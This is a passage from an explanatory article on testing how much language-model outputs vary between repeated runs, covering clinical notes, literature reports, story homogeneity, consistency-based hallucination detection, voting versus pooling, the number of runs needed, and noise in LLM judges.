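| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 2.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% |

These models are now old, but the table shows why a steady length can mislead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the steadiest length, but it wrote less than 1% of what the prompt asked for. He et al. call this "pseudo-stability". Google's ten reports were similar in length but not in content, which is a different problem.

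Large differences in length between runs are more informative, even though a story could arguably be short in one run and long in another. When the VOLTBench researchers read the most variable outputs, they mostly found texts that had stopped early or got stuck repeating themselves. The two models with the most variable lengths also had the lowest story-quality scores. A big difference in length is a good reason to read the outputs, though similar lengths don't make reading them unnecessary.

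### The case for getting the same findings each time

Zhai's team regard variation between research reports as a barrier to using them. Someone who asks whether a medicine is safe often can't check the evidence and may trust the answer, so if three runs give conflicting advice, some users will follow bad advice. A financial analyst can check the evidence, but if every run gives the same investment a different risk profile, the analyst has to check them all, which takes up the time the software was supposed to save.

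*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar view of AI systems that carry out tasks. It draws on aviation and nuclear power, where engineers treat variation as a liability even when average performance is acceptable, because nobody can plan around an unpredictable system.

The argument that variation is a fault is most convincing when every run has the same evidence and the question has one answer, as with the financial data in *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*. Two runs of a recent model disagreed 12% to 20% of the time, and an older model, Qwen3-32B, did much worse. Its three runs agreed on only 15% of the datasets with a small amount of real predictability. Three coin tosses all match 25% of the time, so with only 20 datasets, this level of agreement is no better than chance.

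Reducing variation doesn't have to make answers worse. Zhai and colleagues had their agent write its notes and reasoning in a fixed format, and run only the early searches that several independent attempts had all proposed. The share of findings that two reports had in common rose from about 17% to 39%, and accuracy rose from 24% to 36%. The test used only 20 questions, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but there was no sign of a loss.

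### The case for variety

In brainstorming and fiction, repetition can be a fault. Someone who asks twice for birthday party ideas wants new ones the second time, and a thousand people who ask for a story don't all want the same one.

The best-known evidence comes from the main experiment in *Artificial Hivemind*, in which each of 25 models responded 50 times, at temperature 1, to each of 100 open-ended requests that real people had sent to a chatbot. For each model and request, the researchers averaged the similarity in meaning over all pairs of responses. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar responses. For example, two Qwen models produced the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

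In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. One metaphor might compare time to a river and another to a thief. The ideas differ, but both texts are about time and are similar in length and style. The researchers therefore measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8.

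Much of the similarity in the original experiment therefore comes from answering the same question. Ordinary pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some repetition remains. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the original experiment had no human responses. In their own test, 80.5% of 750 metaphors from 15 models compared time to a river. But people have made that comparison since antiquity, and nobody knows how often a matched group of human writers would choose it.

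Other studies do include human writers. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) found in *NoveltyBench* that 20 leading models produced significantly less variety than people did, and that larger models often produced less than smaller ones from the same family. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), readers chose which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a third. Stories by language models resembled each other more than human stories did, especially when the same model wrote them.

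Models can repeat very specific details in fiction. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models with prompts such as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories and a character called Elias in 26.5%. The name was about 900 times more frequent than in a collection of contemporary novels. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret", so two of its stories picked at random would both have that title about 31% of the time.

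A person who reads only one of these stories won't notice how similar they are. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), 16 of 100 continuations of a short story by Kafka used a bakery as a landmark. A single continuation could seem original, but reading several was deflating. Repeated runs are therefore as useful for finding too little variation as for finding too much.

### Sorting the content into three lists

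The two sides mostly have different tasks in mind. Rabanser and colleagues want consistent agents, but accept that taking the same steps every time may be less desirable in open-ended creative work, and suggest leaving that measure out of the score for such work. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) define which differences matter for each of eight kinds of task. Solutions to a mathematics problem can use different methods but should reach the same answer. Stories should differ in features such as plot and setting, not just vocabulary.

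In a test of these definitions, 22 people judged whether pairs of responses were meaningfully different. LLM judges that used the definition for each kind of task correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view of people who hadn't seen the definitions, compared with 0.78 for a general similarity score. The test covered only 105 pairs, but it supports deciding what counts as a difference before choosing a score.

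Task categories are still too broad for some decisions about whether variation is a fault. Jain and colleagues put requests for advice in one group, where different views are welcome, and give choosing a Mother's Day gift as their example. But asking whether two medicines are safe to combine is also a request for advice, and Zhai and colleagues want the same answer every time to questions like that.

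It is safer to sort the text's content into three lists. The first is for things that must not change, such as facts from the source, recommendations and warnings. The second is for things that may change, such as the order of topics or the choice between equally good examples. The third is for differences that shouldn't count at all, mostly in wording.

| Text | Must not change | May change | Should not count |
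|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical note about Russell | The kidney stone, the oxycodone dose, the urine tests, the return visit | The heading that covers his father's kidney stones, and whether minor details appear | "Reports pain" or "describes pain" |
| Literature report on a treatment | The conclusion, the strength of the evidence, safety warnings, any study that could change the conclusion | Which of several similar studies serve as examples, and the order of topics | Different phrasing of the same finding |
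| Short story for a child | Whatever the user asked for, such as the length and the reader's age | Plot, setting, characters and tone | Synonyms in what is otherwise the same story |

The two lists need different checks. For the clinical note, the tester counts how many runs contain each item on the first list, and a single run with the wrong dose is a failure. Items on the second list only have to be acceptable, and averaging their differences into a similarity score would make a wrong dose harder to detect.

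Sorting a literature report takes more judgement. Two small studies with similar results may be interchangeable as examples, but neither can replace the one large trial that contradicts them. "The diet reduces infections" and "the diet may reduce infections" describe evidence of different strength, so that difference in wording belongs on the first list. The order of topics can also matter if a serious warning moves from the summary to the last page. Someone who knows the subject should therefore write the lists, preferably before seeing any outputs.

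For the story, a user may want the items on the second list to vary. The tester can check that every story suits a six-year-old, then count how often the same plot, setting or name recurs. High agreement would be good in the first check and bad in the second, so a single stability score combining the two would be meaningless.

### When two good reports share almost nothing

Two literature reports can pass every check on the first list and still have very little in common. Suppose 60 sound studies all support the same conclusion, and each report cites 12 of them at random. By the earlier formula, the Jaccard index for their sources would be

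$$\frac{12}{2 \times 60 - 12} = 0.11.$$

They would typically share two or three studies, yet both could describe their sources accurately and reach the right conclusion. The low overlap in Pykälä and Kaski's experiment therefore doesn't show that any of the ten reports was wrong. Nobody checked whether the reports' main conclusions agreed.

Real literature searches can look like this. Ettien, Downing and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, had 13 medical librarians put the same two requests for articles to six AI tools in 2024, with four to eight people testing each tool. For each tool, they calculated the average share of its testers who saw each real article it produced. This was 87% for OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians, 50% for Claude and 21% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's result is close to the minimum of 17%, which would mean that only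 one of its six testers saw each article.

These runs weren't exact repeats, because some librarians used different versions of the same tool and each asked follow-up questions for more articles. The figures also leave out invented articles, which made up 70% of ChatGPT's citations. But at least 78% of each tool's real articles were relevant, so much of the disagreement was between lists that a reader could reasonably use. The same search in PubMed, a database of medical literature, would have given everyone the same list.

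The variation still matters to someone who receives only one report, because that person can't tell which items the software chose from many and which would have appeared every time. If three of ten security reports mention a flaw in software that a company uses, readers of the other seven won't learn about it from their report and might assume it is unimportant. Two managers at the same company could each receive an accurate report and prepare for different attacks. Ettien and colleagues have the same worry about researchers, who could ask the same question, see different articles and reach different conclusions.

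The request can settle some of these cases. If the manager asks for examples of recent attacks, different runs can give different ones. But if the manager asks for every known flaw in a particular program, any report that leaves one out has failed, even if everything in it is true.

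## Does a stable output tend to be a correct one?

A manager who finds the same warning in all ten security reports might take it more seriously than a warning in only one. That makes sense only if the model repeats true claims more often than false ones. Wu and colleagues argue that consistency might help predict accuracy but is a separate property of the model and prompt, and a short calculation shows why.

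Suppose a model records a particular fact, such as Russell's nausea, with probability q on each run, and that the runs are independent. Two notes agree about the fact if both record it, which has probability q², or if both leave it out, which has probability (1 − q)²:

$$P(\text{agree}) = q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

This comes to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 if q is 0.9, and 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82 if q is 0.1, so a model that nearly always records the nausea gets the same score as one that nearly always misses it. A model that records the nausea in half its notes gets the lowest possible score, 0.5, although its notes are more complete than those of a model that records it in a tenth of them.

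Counting the notes that mention the nausea separates these cases, but it can't show whether a statement is true. An allergy that nobody mentioned gets the same count as a real symptom if each appears in nine notes out of ten.

### Random and systematic errors

Repeated runs expose random errors, which appear in some outputs but not others. If one of Russell's ten notes says "15 mg" instead of "5 mg", it stands out against the other nine. But if the speech recognition has turned "five" into "fifteen" in the transcript, all ten notes may give the wrong dose, and running the prompt more often only makes this systematic error look more trustworthy.

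In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they depend on something irrelevant such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D. They treat misconceptions learned from training data as a separate problem. In a University of Oxford news release (2024), Farquhar said that their method won't catch consistent mistakes, and that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

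How far stability indicates correctness therefore depends on how many of a model's errors are random.

### Checking a text against other samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed using disagreement between samples to find invented content without consulting an outside source. For example, after "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably give "footballer" a high probability, because its training data contained a lot about Messi. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, so different samples will name different ones.

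The method takes one text and checks it sentence by sentence against N more texts from the same prompt. In the best-performing version, a language model reads each sentence alongside each of the other texts and answers whether the text supports it. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score for sentence i is the average,

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n,$$

so a sentence that 15 of 20 texts support scores 0.25, and one that none of them supports scores 1.

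Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style articles by GPT-3, mostly about people. They generated each article at temperature 0 and drew 20 comparison texts at temperature 1. Human annotators found that only 27% of the 1,908 sentences were fully accurate. The researchers then used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each method's scores ranked inaccurate sentences above accurate ones. A random ranking would get 73 out of 100, because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. The best of the five versions of SelfCheckGPT got 93.4, and the worst, which compared sentences by BERTScore, got 82.0. The best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities got 87.5.

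The method was less impressive at the harder task of finding completely wrong sentences in articles that were not false throughout. It scored 53.2, compared with 29.7 for a random ranking.

When they replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the correlation between the method's scores for whole articles and the human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. If a trustworthy source exists, checking a text against it can work better than checking it against other runs. Someone testing clinical notes usually has such a source, the transcript.

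### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues measure disagreement with a single number for each question. They sample ten answers at temperature 1 and sort them into groups, putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together as answers to a question about the capital of France. They then compute the entropy over the groups,

$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c),$$

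where P(c) is the probability that an answer belongs to group c. The main version calculates this from token probabilities. A simpler version, which performed about as well, uses the share of the sampled answers that fall into each group.

If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If all ten differ in meaning, it is ln 10, or 2.30. Suppose the question is what dose Russell received, and seven answers say 5 mg while three say 15 mg. The entropy is

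$$-(0.7 \ln 0.7 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) = 0.61.$$

The entropy would also be 0.61 if three answers gave 5 mg and seven gave 15 mg, for the same reason that the two values of q produced the same agreement. Entropy indicates that the dose is uncertain, but not which dose is correct.

The researchers tested the method on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and school mathematics, with six models that are now old. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, averaged 0.691. They counted all errors, including systematic ones that the method can't detect, so random errors must have been common in these models.

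Grouping by meaning can also produce false alarms. A model asked when a British television company launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

The models in this experiment answered from memory. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that came with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when they had them. A model that writes a clinical note is given the transcript, so its mistakes are more likely to be omissions or misreadings than guesses about things it never learned. These results don't show how well disagreement predicts those mistakes.

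### From whole answers to single claims

Semantic entropy works best when an answer contains a single claim. Whole clinical notes rarely entail each other, so ten notes about Russell would usually form ten groups unless the model repeated itself exactly. The entropy would be 2.30 for nearly every patient, whether the notes gave different doses or differed only in mentioning a father's kidney stones.

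Generating each sentence several times doesn't solve the problem, because the versions can differ and still all be true. Farquhar and colleagues point out that one version of a sentence in a biography might describe the person's family and the next their profession.

The researchers split each biography into factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim could answer. GPT-4, which had written the biographies, then answered each question three times, and the researchers computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

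The questions are new prompts, so this no longer quite tests intra-prompt stability. A model could answer "What dose of oxycodone did the doctor prescribe?" correctly every time and still leave the dose out of half its notes.

Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared this approach with one that keeps the original prompt. The second method splits one text into claims and uses an entailment model to estimate how strongly each of the other texts supports each claim. The average over the m other texts is the claim's score:

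$$\text{support}(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j \text{ entails } s).$$

They had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write 500 biographies each and answer 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, the model wrote one main response and ten more for comparison. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models, using the best version of each method.

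| What the method checks | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim against the other texts | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Each sentence against the other texts | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Answers to questions made from each claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

More elaborate methods, which map the links between all the claims and all the texts, raised the best result only to 0.80.

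Sentences are harder to classify than claims, partly because one sentence can contain both true and false information. The questions did badly because some had several correct answers, so different answers looked like a sign of error even when all were correct. For example, "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is true, but "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" can also be answered with comedian, writer or presenter. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but gives the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues had better results with questions, probably because their claims were larger and contained more detail.

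### What an AUROC of 0.8 means in practice

Even with the best method, a false claim had at least as much support as a true one in about one comparison out of five. The method is accurate enough to decide which claims to check first, but not to approve a claim without checking it.

Low support doesn't always mean a claim is false. In the earlier example of 60 equally good studies, any one study appears in only a fifth of the reports, even if every citation is accurate. Bouchard and colleagues could have avoided penalising such claims by counting only contradictions, but treating missing support as a bad sign predicted errors better for all five models on both sets of prompts. In these texts, details that the other runs left out were apparently often wrong.

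The labels may exaggerate that pattern. A language model marked each claim by comparing it with the relevant Wikipedia article. If a true but obscure detail wasn't in the article, the model could mark it as wrong, and other runs would be unlikely to repeat it.

Disagreement between runs can also help rank whole texts by accuracy. When Bouchard and colleagues averaged the support for all the claims in a biography, the best averages had correlations of 0.60 to 0.74 with the share of claims that were correct. BERTScore on the full texts did nearly as well, at 0.54 to 0.67. Although BERTScore hardly registers a changed dose and can't show which claims are wrong, it can detect when most of a biography changes between runs, as happens when a model knows little about the person.

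### Long answers with an exact solution

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) avoid unreliable labels by using long tasks that have only one right answer. They tested 55 models on their benchmark, SALT, whose tasks include multiplying matrices, predicting the output of a piece of code, and replacing every letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. A program checks each number, letter or word.

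SALT's confidence scores come from token probabilities or from prompting the model for its confidence, not from comparing repeated runs. Token probabilities are closely related to stability, though, because a token with a probability of 0.95 will recur in most runs that reach the same point. The results are therefore indirect evidence about whether comparing repeated runs would reveal the errors.

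For many models, the scores hardly distinguished right items from wrong ones within the same answer, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7. Pooling items from different answers can raise the AUROC, because a model may be more confident about an easy matrix than a hard one. In that case, the scores show which answers are risky, but not where the mistakes are. Each biography figure also pools claims from hundreds of texts, so some of the 0.80 may come from telling famous people apart from obscure ones.

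Errors also came in clusters. When 15% of the earlier items in an answer were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. To test whether earlier errors cause later ones, Amit and colleagues planted mistakes in partly finished DNA sequences and had the models continue them. The models then made more mistakes. One early error can therefore produce many differences between two runs.

Reasoning made models more accurate but their errors harder to find. Amit and colleagues compared models of the same type and size with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the share of correct items by an average of 78.2% in relative terms, but lowered AUROC by 23.3%.

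### Errors that every run repeats

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a model repeats across samples. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent ones stayed about the same or rose. Suppose a smaller model makes 20 inconsistent and 5 consistent errors in a hundred claims, and a larger one makes 5 of each. The larger model is much more accurate, but a stability test would miss half of its errors instead of a fifth.

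*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) reports a similar pattern on trivia questions with short answers. The best measure of agreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3 8B, a small model, but about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pattern reversed on questions about people and things of varying fame, where the AUROC was 0.77 and 0.79 for the two larger models and 0.67 for Llama.

Agreement was almost useless for questions that have no answer. The models gave confident, made-up answers 88% to 93% of the time, and the best AUROC was 0.59 for Llama and 0.50 for the other two. Chauhan also describes how a guess can be consistent. A model asked for an obscure person's occupation may guess a common one, such as "politician", and repeat it in every sample.

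Comparing different models may help detect such errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that consistent errors often differ between models, and that using a second model's internal activations improved detection. But two models that learned the same misconception would still agree.

### Stable answers that don't match the people

*Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (Huang and Lee, 2026) reports an experiment in which simulated survey answers were highly stable but not highly accurate. Huang and Lee gave three models short profiles of 340 real Americans, covering age, sex, education, income, religion and party, and asked the models to predict how each person had answered two questions about vaccines. They repeated each request ten times at a temperature of 0.2 and used the most common answer.

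The table shows the results for whether people agreed that vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale. The last column is a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones.

| Predictor | Agreement among ten runs (alpha) | Agreement with the real people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.970 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.972 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.600 | 0.14 |
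| Ordinary statistical model | – | 0.34 |

For the other question, about confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, Claude had an alpha of 0.976 and Gemini had 0.984. The highest kappa among the language models was Gemini's 0.43, and the statistical model's was 0.48.

Low kappas are partly unavoidable here, since six facts about a person don't determine their opinions. The statistical model used the same six facts and did only slightly better than Claude on vaccine safety. But Claude also made a large systematic error, predicting that 34% of people would disagree that vaccines are safe when only 4% did. Repeating the prompt couldn't reveal this error, because Claude gave nearly the same answers every time.

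The least stable model also agreed least with people on vaccine safety, which fits the idea that instability is a warning sign. But three models are too few to establish a trend, and the two stable models had almost identical alphas but different kappas.

### Does combining several runs help?

If random errors vary between runs, it might be possible to remove them by combining the runs. One way is to keep only the claims that appear in most of the texts. Another is to pool every claim that appears in any of them. With three independent runs, a claim that appears in each with probability q survives a majority vote with probability

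$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3,$$

and enters the pool with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^3.$$

Some invented values of q show the costs:

| Claim | In one run | After a majority vote | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and usually recorded | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |
| True, but often left out | 30% | 22% | 66% |
| False, and random | 10% | 3% | 27% |
| False, and systematic | 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

A majority vote removes most randomly invented details but also loses true details that the model often omits. Pooling recovers many of those true details but also includes more invented ones. Both methods make a systematic error more likely to appear.

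Bouchard and colleagues tested a filter that works much like a vote on biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They dropped the half of the claims with the least support from other runs, and the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, the filter removed about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones. A less strict filter would keep more true claims and more false ones.

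The 90% figure applies to the claims that survived. Someone still has to turn them back into prose, and a language model could introduce new errors in doing so.

*Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) argues for merging responses. Its method takes individual facts from several responses and combines those it judges to be authentic. On four sets of questions with long answers, this did better than having a model choose the single most consistent response. Choosing one response can't restore anything that response left out. *Integrative Decoding* (2024) tests a simpler form of merging, in which the model reads several responses, merges the correct information and answers again. The model must recognise which information is correct, which is hard if it repeats the same error each time.

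Kernberg's clinical notes suggest how pooling and voting might affect omissions. An average note had about 68% of the expected facts right, and only 17% of the facts were right in none of the three notes. Pooling the notes could therefore raise the share to 83%, if someone chose the right version wherever the notes conflicted. A majority vote would keep the 53% that were right in all three notes, plus any that were right in two. If half of the 30% that varied were right in two notes, the vote would yield 68%, no more than an average single note.

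Pooling would also collect the statements that had no basis in the transcripts. The notes averaged about 2.5 of these each, so three notes that shared none would produce a pool of about 7.4. A vote would remove any that appeared in only one note.

For clinical notes, it makes more sense to pool the claims from all three notes and then check each one against the transcript. Pooling recovers facts that a single note missed, and checking can remove invented claims even if all three notes contain them. The 17% of facts that no note got right would still be missing or wrong.

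## How many runs are needed, and what should be reported?

Kernberg and colleagues generated three notes for each patient, and Carandang and colleagues generated ten. Whether either number is enough depends on what the test is meant to measure. A few runs per patient can show how much two notes typically differ, if the test covers many patients. Finding an error that affects one in twenty notes about a particular patient takes far more runs for that patient.

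### Rare errors

Suppose a model gets Russell's dose wrong in 5% of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability that at least one of k notes contains the error is

$$1-(1-0.05)^k.$$

A test that finds no errors can still leave room for a high error rate. If the true rate is p, all k notes are correct with probability $(1-p)^k$. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the usual 95% upper limit,

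$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/k},$$

which is close to 3/k once there are 30 runs or more.

| Runs | Chance of seeing a 5% error at least once | Upper limit on the error rate if no errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 63% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 30 | 79% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 95% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 3.0% |

Ten correct notes about Russell therefore can't rule out a wrong dose in a quarter of all runs.

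These figures apply to a single patient. If every patient's note had the same 5% chance of a wrong dose, three runs on each of 112 transcripts would produce about 17 wrong doses, and the tester would almost certainly notice the problem. Running the same transcript many times matters when an error happens only in certain consultations, such as those in which the doctor changes the dose halfway through.

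Pooling notes from many patients can also make the upper limit on the error rate too low. If none of 1,120 notes, ten from each of 112 transcripts, had a wrong dose, the formula would give an upper limit of about 0.3%, but this is valid only if the notes are independent. If some transcripts cause the error every time and the rest never do, ten notes from one transcript provide no more evidence than one. The upper limit is then 2.6% of transcripts, which is the safer figure to report.

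### More runs or more inputs?

Testers usually have a fixed budget, so more runs per input means fewer inputs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, work out the trade-off for an average score over N inputs with k runs each:

$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nk}.$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between inputs and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance between runs on the same input. If the total number of runs, Nk, is fixed, adding inputs shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. In their example, the variance between questions is five times the variance between runs, and there is money for 400 runs. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each.

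By this formula, one run per input is always best, but measuring stability takes at least two. Two may be enough to estimate average agreement. Suppose that in a fifth of consultations a model picks between two doses at random, and in the rest it always gives the same dose. Two notes from the same consultation then agree on the dose 90% of the time. With 400 notes, testing 200 consultations twice estimates that figure with a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, while testing 40 consultations ten times gives 3.2.

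However, two runs would miss half of the unstable consultations, because both notes would happen to give the same dose. Ten runs would miss only one in 512. Two runs therefore work well for estimating the average but poorly for identifying which patients are affected.

*Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how well LLM judges agree with themselves, offers some evidence that a few runs are enough to estimate average agreement. It measured agreement over three runs and found no significant difference with up to five.

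Comparing two systems may take more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many times each coding system would have to attempt the whole benchmark for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a typical amount of variation, detecting a difference of five percentage points takes two attempts, two points takes nine, and one point takes 36, since halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed.

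### Why 45 pairs are not 45 observations

The 45 pairs from ten notes aren't independent, since one note that differs from the other nine causes nine disagreements. Suppose each note has a 10% chance of giving the same wrong dose. Over repeated ten-note tests, the share of agreeing pairs would have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, compared with under 6 if the pairs were independent. In this example, the ten notes contain about as much information as six independent pairs, so an interval that treats them as 45 will be far too narrow.

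A better way to calculate the interval is to resample the inputs. For a test with 112 transcripts, the software draws 112 transcripts at random, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the notes for each transcript it draws and recalculates the result. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This method, called a bootstrap, keeps notes from the same transcript together, so it doesn't treat them as independent evidence.

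In Fox and colleagues' census of commercial note-writing products, a panel of models upheld 10.5% of 5,898 suspected errors. The interval was 9.7% to 11.3% when they treated the suspected errors as independent, and 8.9% to 12.1%, about twice as wide, when they resampled whole consultations. The method made little difference to the interval for the share of notes with at least one verified failure, probably because each consultation had about four notes but about 42 suspected errors.

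### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, is a common way to summarise repeated scores. It divides the variance between inputs by the total variance:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}.$$

In the earlier invented example, the number of facts in a note had a variance of 9 between runs. If the average number of facts has a variance of 36 between patients, the ICC is 36/(36 + 9), or 0.8, so 80% of the variance comes from differences between patients and 20% from differences between runs. Like alpha, the ICC falls when patients are more alike. If the variance between patients were only 9, the ICC would be 0.5.

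A high ICC can therefore coexist with scores that usually differ between runs. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) had three models score 996 students' answers to science questions three times each. GPT's scores had an ICC of 0.935 for a single run, but exact agreement between runs averaged only 36%. The typical difference was about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. The answers ranged from correct to irrelevant, so scores differed much more between answers than between runs.

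*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* reports a simulation in which a related coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 for a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. The paper recommends reporting the spread of the scored texts next to any such coefficient. For stability, it also makes sense to report the run-to-run variation in its original units, such as facts per note, because a reader can interpret it without knowing how varied the patients were.

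### Tests with 64 and 100 runs

Mustahsan and colleagues applied the ICC to AI systems that search the web and use tools to answer questions. They ran most systems 64 times per question and marked each answer right or wrong. To see how quickly the ICC settled, they recalculated it with fewer runs. These are some of the results for GAIA, a benchmark with three levels of difficulty:

| Runs per question | GPT-4o, hardest level | GPT-5, hardest level | GPT-5, easiest level |
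|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.428 | 0.686 | 0.797 |
| 8 | 0.341 | 0.636 | 0.779 |
| 16 | 0.322 | 0.631 | 0.775 |
| 32 | 0.313 | 0.631 | 0.776 |
| 64 | 0.304 | 0.629 | 0.774 |

They conclude that 8 to 16 runs are enough for the two easier levels and about 32 for the hardest.

Much of the downward drift seems to come from the formula Mustahsan and colleagues use. They estimate the variance between questions from each question's average score, but those averages still contain run-to-run noise with variance $\sigma_w^2/k$. With few runs, this makes the questions look more different than they are. For GPT-5 on the easiest level with two runs, this noise alone would raise an ICC of 0.774 to 0.797, the value in the table. A tester can subtract the noise, as with the averages for different wordings, and may then need fewer runs than they recommend.

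Their results also show why the ICC shouldn't be the only measure of stability. On the hardest level, the ICC roughly doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which they interpret as greater consistency. But their variances imply that two runs of GPT-4o had different outcomes on about 9% of the questions, compared with 19% for GPT-5. GPT-4o got only 6.6% of the answers right, so its runs mostly agreed by failing the same questions. GPT-5 had a higher ICC because it did well on some questions and badly on others, which increased the variance between questions.

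In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) repeated each prompt 100 times. They wrote a benchmark of 100 data science questions from university courses and tested 41 of them on OpenAI models that are now old. In every category but one, GPT-4o became less stable as questions got harder. In the least stable groups, such as medium-difficulty questions about charts, its runs split almost evenly between complete success and failure.

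Ni and colleagues don't examine how soon their results settled or say how many repetitions a practical test needs. If an answer is right about half the time, the margin of error for that question is about 10 percentage points with 100 runs and 31 with ten. To estimate the average over the whole benchmark, though, it would have been better to divide the same 4,100 runs among all 100 questions, with 41 runs each.

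The large number of runs is more useful for checking separate parts of an answer. In one regression task, the numerical results were accurate in 92% of runs, but 51% of the answers did not address the p-value, which indicates how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. A single overall score would have hidden this omission, just as a similarity score can hide a missing prescription.

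### Noise in the scorer

An LLM judge's verdicts also vary between runs, which can make identical notes seem to differ. *Rating Roulette* found low agreement when judges assessed the same open-ended conversations three times. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.27 for Llama 3.1 to 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two responses 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict for that task. For half of the tasks, the rate was at most 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but each model had eight tasks with a rate above 20%. It took 11 runs on average to match the majority verdict of all 50 runs with 95% probability, and 15 for the most variable tasks.

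Some of those changes may not be random, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses and one judge tended to favour whichever came first. The responses were also deliberately close in quality, which made it hard to choose between them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found much less noise when models scored essays. One run was reliable enough for nine of the 12 judges, and two were enough for the rest. For the 11 judges also tested at temperature 0, setting the temperature to 0.7 accounted for between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variation. The two studies' results differ so much that testers need to measure their own judge's noise on their own texts.

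The tester can do this by having the judge score the same note several times. If the scores are numbers, the tester can then subtract the judge's variance from the total, as with the variance from wording.
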